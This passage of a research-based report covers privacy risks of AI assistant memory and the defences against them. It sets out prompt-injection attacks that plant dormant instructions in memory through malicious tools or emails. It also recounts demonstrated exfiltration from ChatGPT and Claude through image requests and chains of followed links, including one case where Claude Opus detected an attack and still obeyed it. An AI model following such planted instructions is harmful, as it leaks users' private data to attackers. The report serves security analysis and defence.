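as large as possible. The attacker cannot see the store, but can compute embeddings for the records that have already arrived and use them as a rough map of the explored regions. One search mode starts from records near the edge of a known region and looks for neighbours. The other uses keywords that are far in meaning from everything found so far, which can reach a separate part of the person's life. The program switches modes when several searches in a row find nothing new.

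Each search mode soon stops finding new records when used alone. In 200 queries, the researchers recovered about 80 records with the edge search, about 100 with the keyword search and about 180 with both. Even when they gave the earlier methods SPORE's separation of instruction and topic, SPORE recovered nearly twice as many records, so much of its advantage comes from the search.

The tool can leave a dormant instruction before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls. If the instruction stays only in the current conversation, the user's next question can restart the extraction, even if that question is unrelated to the tool, but the instruction disappears when the user opens a new chat. If the agent writes the instruction into long-term memory, which also holds the records the attacker wants, a question on a similar subject may retrieve it weeks later and restart the extraction.

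### What the experiments recovered

Gao and colleagues built their test agents locally. Each agent had a store of 200 records, taken either from conversations between patients and doctors or from LoCoMo, a collection of long dialogues about everyday life. The researchers tried three models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model) and three memory frameworks. One framework retrieves records by similarity, another also generates reflections on them, and the third determines when retrieval is needed and summarises the results.

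The main results use GPT-5-mini with the simplest framework. A trigger is a user request that calls the malicious tool.

| Triggers and persistence | SPORE, medical | Best earlier method, medical | SPORE, everyday | Best earlier method, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 triggers, nothing left behind | 80.0% | 30.0% | 57.5% | 15.5% |
| 20 triggers, restarts within a chat | 47.0% | 21.5% | 44.0% | 15.5% |
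| 1 trigger, restarts within a chat | 14.0% | 8.0% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 1 trigger, instruction kept in long-term memory | 76.5% | not given | 69.0% | not given |

The first condition used 200 triggers, although the researchers call it "trigger-unlimited". SPORE recovered 160 of the 200 medical records (80 percent), compared with 60 for RAG-Thief, 25 for IKEA and 6 for MEXTRA. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the earlier attacks were not designed for tools, and MEXTRA's result is weak evidence of how it performs on a shared store.

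Changing the model made only a moderate difference on the medical records, where SPORE recovered 75.5 percent with Gemini and 69.0 percent with DeepSeek. The number of records returned per search mattered more. SPORE recovered roughly 60 percent when each search returned two records and 90.5 percent when each returned six. Retrieving fewer records would slow the attack but might also make the assistant less helpful.

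SPORE barely beat RAG-Thief in one case, which used everyday records and the framework that controls and summarises retrieval. After 200 triggers, SPORE had recovered 26.5 percent and RAG-Thief 25.5 percent. After 20 triggers, SPORE was behind, with 14.0 percent to RAG-Thief's 25.5 percent. What ChatGPT stores about most people is more like everyday records than medical consultations, so the 80 percent figure is probably not the best estimate for a personal assistant.

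Some of the paper's figures also conflict. RAG-Thief scores 30.0 percent in the main comparison, but in a later experiment that includes the same setting, all the earlier methods, RAG-Thief included, score below 10 percent. SPORE recovers 160 records in the main comparison but about 180 in the test of its search modes. Variation between runs, which the paper does not report, might explain these differences. The finding that SPORE can recover a large part of a store still holds, but the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

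### How much one trigger can yield

In the main setting, one cycle of the attack has five rounds and each search returns three records. The tool spends the opening round on the instruction and the last on arranging a restart, which leaves three rounds for searching:

(5 − 2) × 3 = 9 records

One cycle therefore extracts nine records, or 4.5 percent of a 200-record store, assuming that no record comes back twice. One trigger yielded about that many on the everyday data, 10 records, but 28 on the medical data, roughly three cycles' worth, because the user's later questions in the same chat restarted the attack.

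Adding triggers brings diminishing returns. Five triggers extracted 50 medical records and 20 extracted 94, so the last 15 added about three each. When the instruction was kept in long-term memory, one trigger led to the extraction of 153 medical records, which would take at least 17 cycles of nine records each.

The 76.5 percent figure comes from a test in which the simulated user, after the trigger, asked 200 everyday questions, all close in meaning to the subject in which the attacker had hidden the instruction. With less similar questions, the share fell to 42.0 percent. Someone who asked five such questions a day would need 40 days to reach 200, and could delete the planted record or remove the tool during that time.

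Nine records would be more than a quarter of the average ChatGPT memory file in Dash and colleagues' audit, which held about 32 notes. Gao and colleagues point out that the access token an agent presents can include the user's identity, so a malicious tool that requires the user to sign in may be able to link every stolen record to that user.

### Whether SPORE would work on ChatGPT or Claude

SPORE's search requires an application that retrieves memories automatically at each step and uses the tool's latest reply as the search text. Gao and colleagues list ChatGPT as a system with automatic retrieval, but OpenAI says ChatGPT does not search past chats for every reply. Claude shows its searches in the conversation, so a user might notice a long series of them.

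If the application inserts a summary into every chat, the attacker would not need to map the store, but older details missing from the summary would be harder to reach.

Besides their local agents, Gao and colleagues tested agents they built on Dify and Coze, two commercial platforms for making AI agents, with Mem0 as the memory and the medical records as data. With frequent triggers, SPORE recovered 53.0 percent on Dify and 60.5 percent on Coze. With the instruction kept in long-term memory, it recovered 34.0 percent on Dify and 29.5 percent on Coze. The tests used isolated copies containing no real users' data, but the researchers, like an attacker, could not see the platforms' inner workings. They did not test ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as products.

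The attack also requires the victim to have connected the malicious tool, and the victim may notice it. In the 80 percent result, the agent answered the user's question properly only 61.5 percent of the time, so a frequent user would have seen many failures. Gemini was less conspicuous, with 84 percent proper answers, and reached 98 percent when the instruction was in long-term memory. The main assistants now run on much newer models, which may resist these instructions better. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of prompt injection against agents with memory, found that success and persistence vary substantially between systems and models, so these percentages may not hold for untested products.

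### Defences against a malicious tool

Gao and colleagues tested two defences in the condition with 200 triggers. One added a rule to the agent's standing instructions against sending private data. The other had a second model inspect each tool reply for signs of prompt injection.

| Defence | SPORE | RAG-Thief | IKEA | MEXTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Inspecting tool replies | 54.0% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% |
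| Stricter standing instructions | 32.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The stricter instructions stopped nearly all extraction by RAG-Thief and IKEA, but SPORE still extracted 65 records. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the automated search they used to write SPORE's instructions, which favours wording that gets past a model's safety rules. They didn't report results for the two defences combined, and a single added rule is a fairly weak defence compared with what a large provider could build.

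They recommend applying isolation to tools as well as users. The platform would sort records by sensitivity and give each tool only the kinds it needs, so a weather service could receive the user's city but no health information. This works like the purpose labels of the restricted-use view, with the tool's identity as the purpose. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes a related measure, filtering memories by audience before they enter the context window.

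Filtering the search may not be enough, because a record retrieved for the user's own question stays in the conversation, and the assistant could send it out in a later tool call. The platform would also have to check outgoing requests. Gao and colleagues did not build or test their proposal, and free text is hard to sort for the reasons Sampson and Bogen gave.

The same research group has since attacked the information behind an agent's tools, such as a company's uploaded files, rather than users' memories. Zang and colleagues' ToolSiphon asks the agent ordinary-looking questions and recovers 74.3 percent of source records on average when the attacker has rough descriptions of the agent's other tools. Isolating each user's data does not protect these files, because the agent has permission to draw on them for everyone.

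### An attack that arrives by email

An attacker who uses a malicious tool has to persuade someone to connect it, but anyone can send an email. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which a single email plants an instruction in the assistant's memory. The instruction does nothing until the user mentions a sensitive subject, perhaps months later. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker.

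This attack takes what the user says next rather than the existing records. Memory carries the instruction from one conversation to another. Storing fewer facts about the user would not stop the attack, but deleting memories after a short time would limit how long the instruction could last.

Das and colleagues used a simulated email assistant with invented users. The attacker controlled only the contents of incoming email. A program wrote and improved the emails, and the researchers tested the best ones on users and requests the program had not seen. The sensitive subjects were finance, health, law, tax and identity documents. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if all the personal information in the user's message reached the attacker.

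After 100 harmless conversations, the success rates were:

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| List of saved notes | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Retrieval from past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Recent history kept in the context window | 100% | 60% |

Results depend heavily on the combination of model and memory, as GPT-5-mini's 15 percent with a list of saved notes shows. Emails optimised against GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70 percent of trials with retrieval from past conversations, but never with Mem0. Each figure comes from 60 runs, and the order of the harmless conversations considerably affected the outcome, so small differences between designs mean little.

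Das and colleagues compared four defences. The first let the assistant save only what the user typed. The second stopped it from saving anything from a session in which it had read outside material. The third cut each record to 80 characters, leaving little room for a hidden instruction. The fourth and strictest let the assistant save outside material but stopped it from sending anything afterwards.

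| Defence, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Attack success across memory designs | Average task success with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80–100% | 99% |
| Save only the user's words | 5–10% | 89% |
| Save nothing after reading outside material | 0–5% | 71% |
| Cut records to 80 characters | 20–85% | 89% |
| Block sending after outside material | 0% | 71% |

Shortening the records did not lower the attack's success rate against the list of saved notes, which stayed at 85 percent because the program found shorter instructions. Saving only the user's words preserved more of the assistant's usefulness, but the assistant largely forgot its own earlier suggestions, such as a plan it had drawn up.

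The strictest defence labels every conversation and record as clean or tainted. A conversation starts clean, becomes tainted when the assistant reads the inbox or retrieves a tainted record, and stays tainted until it ends. Any record the assistant writes takes the conversation's label, and the software blocks all sending from a tainted conversation. In the attack, the assistant writes the planted record after reading the inbox, so the record is tainted. Retrieving it taints the later conversation, and the software blocks the email. This proves that the attack cannot succeed, assuming the software never loses track of a label, for instance when the assistant rewrites an old record.

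This defence severely limits an email assistant, which cannot read a message and then send the reply without the user stepping in. Two of the seven kinds of task in the benchmark failed completely. An assistant that only answered questions about the inbox would be much less limited.

*PerMIT* (2026) aims for a less drastic guarantee. Lin and colleagues describe a system that requires confirmation of the exact value for a particular tool when that value comes from outside material. The proof checker Lean has verified the system's central claims for a single user. These claims concern the integrity of the assistant's actions, so they do not by themselves determine which of the user's own facts a tool should receive.

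Nobody seems to have tried the labelling defence on SPORE. If the software treated every outside tool as both a source of untrusted text and a place where data could leak, the tool's first reply would taint the conversation, and the software would block the repeated calls that SPORE needs. The same rule would also stop an assistant from checking the weather and then booking a train. It would not block the first call, so Dana's request for an appointment could still include the name of her drug.

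## Thefts demonstrated on products people use

The strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested stops an assistant from sending anything once it has read outside material. ChatGPT and Claude are less strict because people expect them to open a web page and then do something with it. Since 2024, researchers have shown several times that outsiders could extract private information from both. Criminals have also stolen chats, login sessions and memory files from real people, mostly with simpler methods.

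### A planted memory in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, who later worked out how ChatGPT summarised past chats, first tested its list of saved memories. In *ChatGPT*, a May 2024 post on his blog Embrace The Red, he describes hiding instructions in a Google document and in an image, then having ChatGPT work with them. The instructions made ChatGPT save false memories about him, dozens at once in some tests, and could also make it delete all its memories of him. Hiding instructions in web pages worked less reliably. The main warning was a "Memory updated" notice above the reply. OpenAI closed his report, treating the problem as one of model safety rather than security.

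In June 2024 Rehberger sent OpenAI another demonstration, this time of data theft, in which the planted memory instructed ChatGPT to pass on whatever the user wrote. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that ChatGPT's Mac app would load images from outside servers. An image's address can contain text, so a request for an invisible image could send the user's message and ChatGPT's answer to the attacker.

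The victim only had to use ChatGPT on one malicious web page or document. The application then inserted the planted note into every new chat, as it did with any saved memory, and the attacker received those chats too. SPORE's dormant instruction also exploits this persistence.

OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about three months after Rehberger's report. He first reported the image problem in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on image addresses, but only to the web version, and it later released Mac and Android apps with the same vulnerability. The September fix blocked the route used to send the text out. Embrace The Red warned at the time that a web page could still write to a user's memory, so users needed to review their stored memories.

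Planting an instruction has probably become harder since then. In April 2026, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* quoted lines Anthropic had added to Claude's standing instructions that told it never to save passwords or store commands word for word. Rehberger found lasting instructions harder to plant in reasoning models such as Claude Opus. But in the same test, Opus detected the attack and still followed the attacker's instructions.

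### Answers hidden in a choice of links

An attacker can learn a secret from which web address an assistant opens, even if the assistant never writes the secret down. ChatGPT had a rule that it would open a web address only if the complete address appeared in the prompt, which prevented it from adding the user's details to an address. Schwartzman (2024), in *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection*, got around this rule by supplying several complete addresses, one for each age range. The address that ChatGPT opened revealed the user's age range to the server.

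The user had to paste a long piece of text, such as code, without noticing the instruction inside it. If ChatGPT did not yet know the user's age, an attacker could use one injection to tell it to remember any hints and a later one to collect the answer. OpenAI judged the report not applicable. Schwartzman published it because he considered the problem serious and easy to fix.

Paul's July 2026 demonstration on Claude extended the idea from one choice to many. Claude's browsing tool would open an address only if the user had typed it, a web search had returned it, or a page Claude had already opened linked to it. These rules blocked Paul's first attempt, in which he asked Claude to put his name in an address. But whoever runs a website decides what its pages link to, and Paul set up his site so that the links Claude followed spelled out an answer, one character at a time.

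If every page offers n links and the assistant follows r of them in turn, the number of different answers it can give is

nʳ

Schwartzman's method used a single step (r = 1), so it could distinguish only as many answers as there were addresses in the prompt. With 27 addresses, one for each letter and one for a hyphen, ten steps can distinguish about 200 trillion answers, enough to cover every ten-character name made of those characters.

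In Paul's scenario, the user only had to ask Claude to look at what appeared to be a coffee shop's website. Paul used a fake identity check to persuade Claude to cooperate. The site showed the check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the same page would have seen nothing odd. Paul's server received his full name, employer and home town, and Claude's finished reply gave no sign that these details had been sent.

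The three answers total fewer than 30 characters, so sending them takes fewer than 30 page visits. Sending Dana's whole note about sertraline and light dinners would take about 50, though the drug's name alone needs only ten. At 50 visits per note, the average ChatGPT file in Dash and colleagues' audit, with about 32 notes, might take well over a thousand. Because the channel is so slow, an attacker has good reason to prefer a ready-made summary.

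Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reported Anthropic's response on 15 July, six days after Paul published. The company had removed the browsing tool's ability to follow links on pages it had fetched. It said it paid Paul no bounty because its own staff had already found the problem. Claude's current default is not to save sensitive topics, but this would probably not have protected Paul, because Anthropic's list of such topics does not include names, employers or home towns.

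### Private memory, outside text and a way out

Willison calls the combination behind these attacks the "lethal trifecta": the assistant can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send information out. Each ability is useful by itself. A user who asks Claude to find a restaurant wants it to know their tastes, read reviews and look up opening times.

| Demonstration | Text from the attacker | How data left | Vendor's response |
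|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red, ChatGPT, 2024 | Web page or document | Requests for images | Fixed in the Mac app in September 2024 |
| Schwartzman, ChatGPT, 2024 | Pasted text | Choice among web addresses | Report deemed not applicable |
| Paul, Claude, 2026 | Web page | Series of links followed | Link-following removed by 15 July 2026 |

Taking away any one of the three parts would stop this kind of theft. Both fixes in the table restricted how data could leave and kept the memory in place. This is a sensible place to start, because software can enforce a rule about web addresses even when an injection has completely compromised the model. But the designers have to anticipate every way data could leave. OpenAI's check did not protect its newer apps, and Anthropic's rules did not cover what a series of permitted links could reveal.

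Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes a link that opened Claude with a question already typed in. The user saw a normal question, but pressing Enter also submitted hidden instructions that could give an attacker access to the conversation history and memory. When Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection and was still working on the remaining problems. SecurityBuzz's *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data* attributes the danger to a combination of small design decisions that were much less serious separately.

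In August 2026, Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* reported that a malicious web page could make xAI's assistant Grok disclose a user's chat history, and that the attack still worked on 19 August, about two months after Adversa AI had told xAI about it.

Specially written content could extract chat data from ChatGPT even in Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive setting that OpenAI offers users, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) credits the security company Check Point with discovering the flaw and dates OpenAI's fix to 18 September.

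Attacks can also reach private data outside the assistant's memory. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Manifold Security found a way for any other browser extension to trigger built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. These tasks could read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and they ran silently if the user had let Claude act without asking. This supports Whittaker's point about what agents can access.

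### A link that opened the whole account

In October 2026, a flaw in ChatGPT's website gave attackers much more than a few facts without requiring them to fool a model. Goyal (2026) explains in *Do the Math* that researchers at the company Parameter could use the normal sharing feature to publish a ChatGPT conversation containing malicious code. When another signed-in user opened the link, the code ran as if it were part of ChatGPT's own site. The victim didn't have to install, paste or approve anything.

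The researchers confirmed that their code could list the victim's conversations, read a private one and send its contents to an outside server. They concluded that it could do anything the victim could do on the site, including changing the account. They don't report testing the memory page, but code with that much access could presumably have read it.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October, two days before Goyal published, and paid a $5,000 bounty. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, thought this rather low for such a serious vulnerability. The code used the victim's own access to the account, so neither better judgement by the model nor purpose labels on the notes would have helped. Anything the victim had already deleted from the account would have been harder to reach.

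### Thefts from real users

All the attacks so far were demonstrations, and the published accounts do not identify anyone criminals have robbed this way. Most known thefts from real people began with malware on the victim's computer.

The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that an infostealer, malware that gathers passwords, login data and other files from a computer and sends them to criminals, had copied files belonging to someone's OpenClaw agent. Hudson Rock, the security company that found the case, lists an email address, an access token, private cryptographic keys and the agent's memory files among the stolen data. The malware had no component designed for OpenClaw and took the files in a broad search based on file types and folder names.

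Hudson Rock describes the memory files as a blueprint of the victim's life. It inferred this largely from the agent's instructions, which encouraged the agent to read and organise things boldly. The company thought it "likely" that the files held private messages and calendar events, but published no such contents. The case does show that criminals have taken an assistant's memory from a real person's own computer. Whittaker had warned of the same risk with Recall's snapshots.

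Cybersecurity Help's *Malicious Chrome extensions caught stealing ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations* reports that OX Research found two browser extensions posing as AI sidebar tools. Every 30 minutes, they sent the user's ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations to outside servers, along with the addresses of all open tabs. They had asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data". One had more than 600,000 users, though OX's finding doesn't establish how many of them had conversations stolen. The extensions took conversations rather than the memory store, but a stolen conversation includes any remembered fact that the assistant mentioned in it.

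Criminals have also taken over Claude accounts. In August 2026 Anthropic notified some users that infostealers had copied their Claude sessions, the data that keeps a browser logged in. A thief with a copied session can use the account without the password or the code from the user's phone. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) lists five malware families on Windows and one on a small number of Macs. Anthropic had no reason to think the malware came through Claude. It signed out the affected sessions, removed saved payment cards and began refunding unauthorised charges, but any malware still on a user's computer could copy the next login too.

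The thieves used these accounts to run Claude at the owners' expense. Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026) gives free use of a paid service as the likely motive and mentions fraud with the exposed data only as a possibility. In the passages of the notice that Malwarebytes and Paganini quote, Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone read users' chats or memory. The thieves could have, since a session gives access to the whole account.

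Malware developers are now also targeting AI assistants. In September, BlackFog (2026) examined Bee Stealer, a program rented to criminals and advertised as stealing login data and chat histories from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. BlackFog confirmed that the program looks in both applications' folders but could not verify everything the seller claims it collects. In October, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) described a similar program that takes login data for ChatGPT, Claude and several coding assistants. The security company Symantec analysed it and thinks its operators are after money. They can sell a stolen AI key or run up usage on the victim's account.

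Some intruders don't need malware. Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* reports that scammers got into Claude accounts with stolen sessions and passwords leaked in earlier breaches, then exploited saved payment details and gift subscriptions. A partner or housemate who knows the password, or picks up an unlocked laptop, can open the memory page. Nobody seems to have counted such cases. For someone hiding a pregnancy or planning to leave a violent partner, they could be more dangerous than any attack Rehberger or Paul demonstrated.

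### What a thief could do with a profile

Paul says a stolen profile could be used for blackmail, impersonation and getting past security questions. His own demonstration extracted a home town, which websites have long used to check identity. Memory files may also contain the names of children and spouses, which are other common answers to security questions. Such details are less useful against accounts that require a code from the owner's phone, but a caller who knows them might still persuade staff to reset a password.

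Tailored fraud requires even less information. Someone with Dana's summary would know that she works in logistics and is looking for a job, which is enough to write a convincing message from a fake recruiter. A blackmailer could threaten to reveal the note about sertraline to an employer.

There is good evidence that criminals want profiles of their victims. The infostealer Bee Stealer sends its operators a short AI-written description of each victim, including their likely occupation and the services they use. When BlackFog tested this on a computer with little browser data, the only useful detail in the profile was the country. Another infostealer, VOLTA, has a commercial AI model estimate how much each victim is worth (Dutta, 2026, *VOLTA Malware Steals Gmail and Discord Sessions*) and rank the stolen assets (Markovic, 2026, *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of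 your stolen data*). The research group Cisco Talos analysed VOLTA but did not track whether anyone had used it in a real attack.

Neither program is known to build these profiles from an assistant's memory. Bee Stealer builds its profiles from the general log of stolen data, and BlackFog found no sign that the AI reads the files the program collects separately. This partly supports the objection that a thief with enough raw data can produce a summary without ChatGPT's help. But BlackFog's test showed that a computer with few browser records yields a poor profile, and a memory file could add the family, health and money worries that a list of visited sites leaves out.

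None of these reports identifies a person whom a criminal blackmailed, impersonated or defrauded using an assistant's memory. The documented gains are mostly free use of Claude and fraudulent purchases. Criminals may be choosing what pays best at present. An infostealer usually also collects banking passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and emptying an account is quicker than reading personal information about its owner.

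The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such crimes are not happening. A person who receives a convincing fake job offer cannot easily tell whether the sender learned about them from ChatGPT, LinkedIn or an old data breach. People who pay a blackmailer often keep quiet about it. The victim of an attack like Paul's might never learn of the theft.

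## Access by companies, advertisers, courts and police

The company that runs an assistant already has the assistant's stored records of its users, whereas a thief has to get into an account to read them. The company can use the records within its own policies and the law, and a court can order it to hand them over. Advertising firms have also received parts of people's chats through code that assistant companies put on their own websites.

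### Staff, reviewers and training

OpenAI may train its models on a personal user's chats and memories unless the user has turned that setting off. People may also read some of this material. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can refer an imminent threat to the police. Google has told Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human reviewer to see. Both statements are about chats, not stored memories, but a reviewer who opens a chat will also see any remembered facts the assistant mentioned in it.

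*New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, covers an academic comparison of the policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It criticizes the fine print for giving the providers broad rights in terms that most users will never read. People tell these systems about their symptoms and legal troubles, but no duty of confidentiality like a doctor's or lawyer's applies.

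### Advertisements chosen with the help of memory

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ads appear below replies on the Free and Go plans. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans don't see ads, and neither do users OpenAI identifies as under 18.

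When a user has switched on both memory and ad personalisation, OpenAI may use saved memories and recent chats to choose which ads to show in ChatGPT. Garimella urged researchers to study memory before anyone tied it to an advertising product. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory has been linked to advertising since February.

| User's choice | What can influence the ad |
|---|---|
| Personalisation on, with past chats and memory | The current chat, past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads |
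| Personalisation on, without past chats and memory | The current chat, including personalised replies, and earlier reactions to ads |
| Personalisation off | The current chat, general location and language |
| Ad-free version of the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and features |

The second row leaves a small gap. If ChatGPT uses a remembered fact in a reply, the reply becomes part of the current chat, and the ad system can take that reply into account even though the user has told it not to use memory. To be fairly sure of preventing this, the user would have to turn off personalisation altogether or turn off memory.

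OpenAI launched ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland without personalising them. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that the ads will not use remembered information at first, and that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before that changes.

OpenAI says advertisers never receive chats, memories, names or email addresses, only totals such as views and clicks. Under that policy, a company can't buy a user's file, but it can still learn something from a click. Suppose a career coach asks for an ad to be shown to people who are thinking of leaving their jobs. Anyone who reaches the coach's website through that ad probably fits the description. If they then enter their email address, the coach can identify them as someone who is probably thinking of leaving their job, even though OpenAI disclosed nothing about them.

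OpenAI also keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics. This rule covers where ads appear, but the help page has no similar rule about which memories can be used to choose ads elsewhere. It is therefore unclear whether the note about Dana's sertraline could affect the ads she sees while planning a holiday.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI argues that hundreds of millions of people use the product and that ads help pay for the free and cheap plans. This is a reasonable argument for having ads, but a weaker one for using memory to choose them, since OpenAI is willing to show ads based on the current chat alone. OpenAI doesn't give a figure for how much more ads earn when they're chosen using memory.

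Since December 2025, under a policy announced that October, Meta has used people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Someone who chats about hiking might then see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show ads. At launch the policy did not apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their ad preferences but could not opt out of the practice if they used Meta AI. Because Meta can use the chats that the assistant's memory notes came from, it makes little difference here whether it also reads the notes.

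### Chat titles sent to trackers

Most commercial websites contain small programs from other companies, called trackers, that report what visitors do. A tracker typically sends its owner the page's address and title, along with a cookie, an identifier stored in the visitor's browser. On an AI assistant's site, the page title is often a short summary of the conversation, written by the assistant.

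In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, a manuscript from September 2026, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues tested whether nine AI assistants passed information about users' chats to trackers. Most of the team work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. In Spain in May 2026, they held scripted conversations about health and recorded the traffic from the nine websites and eight Android apps. They varied the cookie choice, the type of account and whether the user shared the chat, according to Rijo (2026) in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*. The team analysed each combination only once because trial runs had given the same result every time.

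All nine assistants contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps also sent information from the conversation. The study concerns chats, and none of the items it lists is a memory file.

| Item | Which assistants sent it | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the chat | Five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Nine trackers |
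| Title of the chat | Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat | Nine companies, including Meta and TikTok |
| Text the user typed | Grok, on shared chats; Perplexity's Android app | Meta and TikTok from Grok; the testing service Wingify from Perplexity |
| Picture of the chat | Grok, on shared chats | TikTok |

The titles can disclose private details. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) reports that when the researchers asked about early signs of Parkinson's disease, Grok titled the chat "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms". Claude titled another chat "Mortgage affordability on $85k salary in NYC", although the researchers did not see Claude send its titles to anyone.

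These items were often sent with something that identified the user, such as a Meta or TikTok cookie or a hashed email address. A hash is a fixed string of characters computed from the address. An advertising platform can link this anonymous-looking string to a user by hashing every address it already knows and looking for a match, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*.

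How much a chat's link reveals depends on who can open it. A ChatGPT or Claude link works only for the account's owner unless the user has shared the chat. Grok's links were open to anyone by default, so a tracker that received one could have read the whole conversation. The researchers have no evidence that any tracker did. They planted test links inside Grok conversations and recorded 70 visits from 14 countries, but the visits don't show who or what opened the links. An assistant may fetch a link itself, as Perplexity did even when the prompt told it not to.

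Refusing cookies helped on some sites, but trackers at four of the nine services still collected data afterwards. Paying for an account made no clear difference. On Claude, refusing cookies stopped the company's servers from sending events to eleven advertising platforms, which an ad blocker in the browser cannot detect. It did not stop Claude's site from sending the user's email address and the web address of the open chat to Intercom, which provides the customer-support window. LeakyLM, the team's first report, found that this happened about every two minutes in every signed-in session, whether or not the user had opened that window. It also found that Anthropic had configured Meta's tracker to leave out conversation titles.

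The researchers wrote to xAI about Grok on 17 April. By September they had received no answer, and the links were still public. Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta on 3 April, possibly because users had just sued it in the United States. OpenAI added a notice about outside trackers to its privacy policy in August, but the researchers don't claim that their work prompted it.

The blogger ndurner, in a post also titled *LeakyLM*, thought the first report was more dramatic than its evidence justified, because only Grok and some versions of Perplexity had sent links that could open a conversation, and the findings about ChatGPT and Claude were narrower. This seems fair about access to whole chats, but it gives too little weight to their titles. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) makes the better complaint that the companies' privacy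 policies mention "business partners" without clearly telling users that parts of their conversations are shared.

### What a tracker could assemble

Other measurements suggest that the problem is common. *Tracking Conversations* found that 17 of 20 chatbots shared information with at least one outside company, and that three smaller ones sent Microsoft the full text of the conversation. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) ran tests from the eastern United States in May 2026 and found that 21 of 42 chatbots sent titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

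Bekos and colleagues also checked whether the recipient could identify the user. Thirteen of their 25 general-purpose chatbots leaked conversation titles or prompts, and for eight of these, one company received both the conversation and the user's email address. Specialised services had the same problem. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, put the title and the email address together in its requests to Meta and to TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

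The results for ChatGPT changed quickly. LeakyLM reported that ChatGPT sent titles to Google from free accounts, and Bekos and colleagues found that it sent them to Meta, but descriptions of the September manuscript don't list ChatGPT among the services that sent titles. By the time Bekos and colleagues ran their second experiment, the trackers they had found in the first were gone from ChatGPT and Grok. Any such finding describes one month and one country, and a company can add or remove a tracker overnight.

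This can produce a similar record of a user without any access to the memory store. Suppose Dana had used an assistant that sends chat titles to other companies. One chat might be called "Light dinners while starting sertraline" and another "Logistics interview preparation". If both titles reached the same company with the same cookie, that company would hold the two facts that make her memory summary sensitive, and she could not correct or delete them in the assistant's settings.

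### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. The newspaper wanted users' chats, including ones OpenAI would normally delete, to find out how often ChatGPT repeated its articles. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered consumer ChatGPT and the service through which developers use OpenAI's models.

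OpenAI objected that this was a large engineering burden and conflicted with European privacy law. Dataconomy reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objections, noting that OpenAI's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons. The company also warned that keeping logs longer would create new risks of a data breach, which is roughly the argument for storing less data. Willison noted that OpenAI's resistance is hard to reconcile with the common belief that it trains on everything users type, regardless of its promises.

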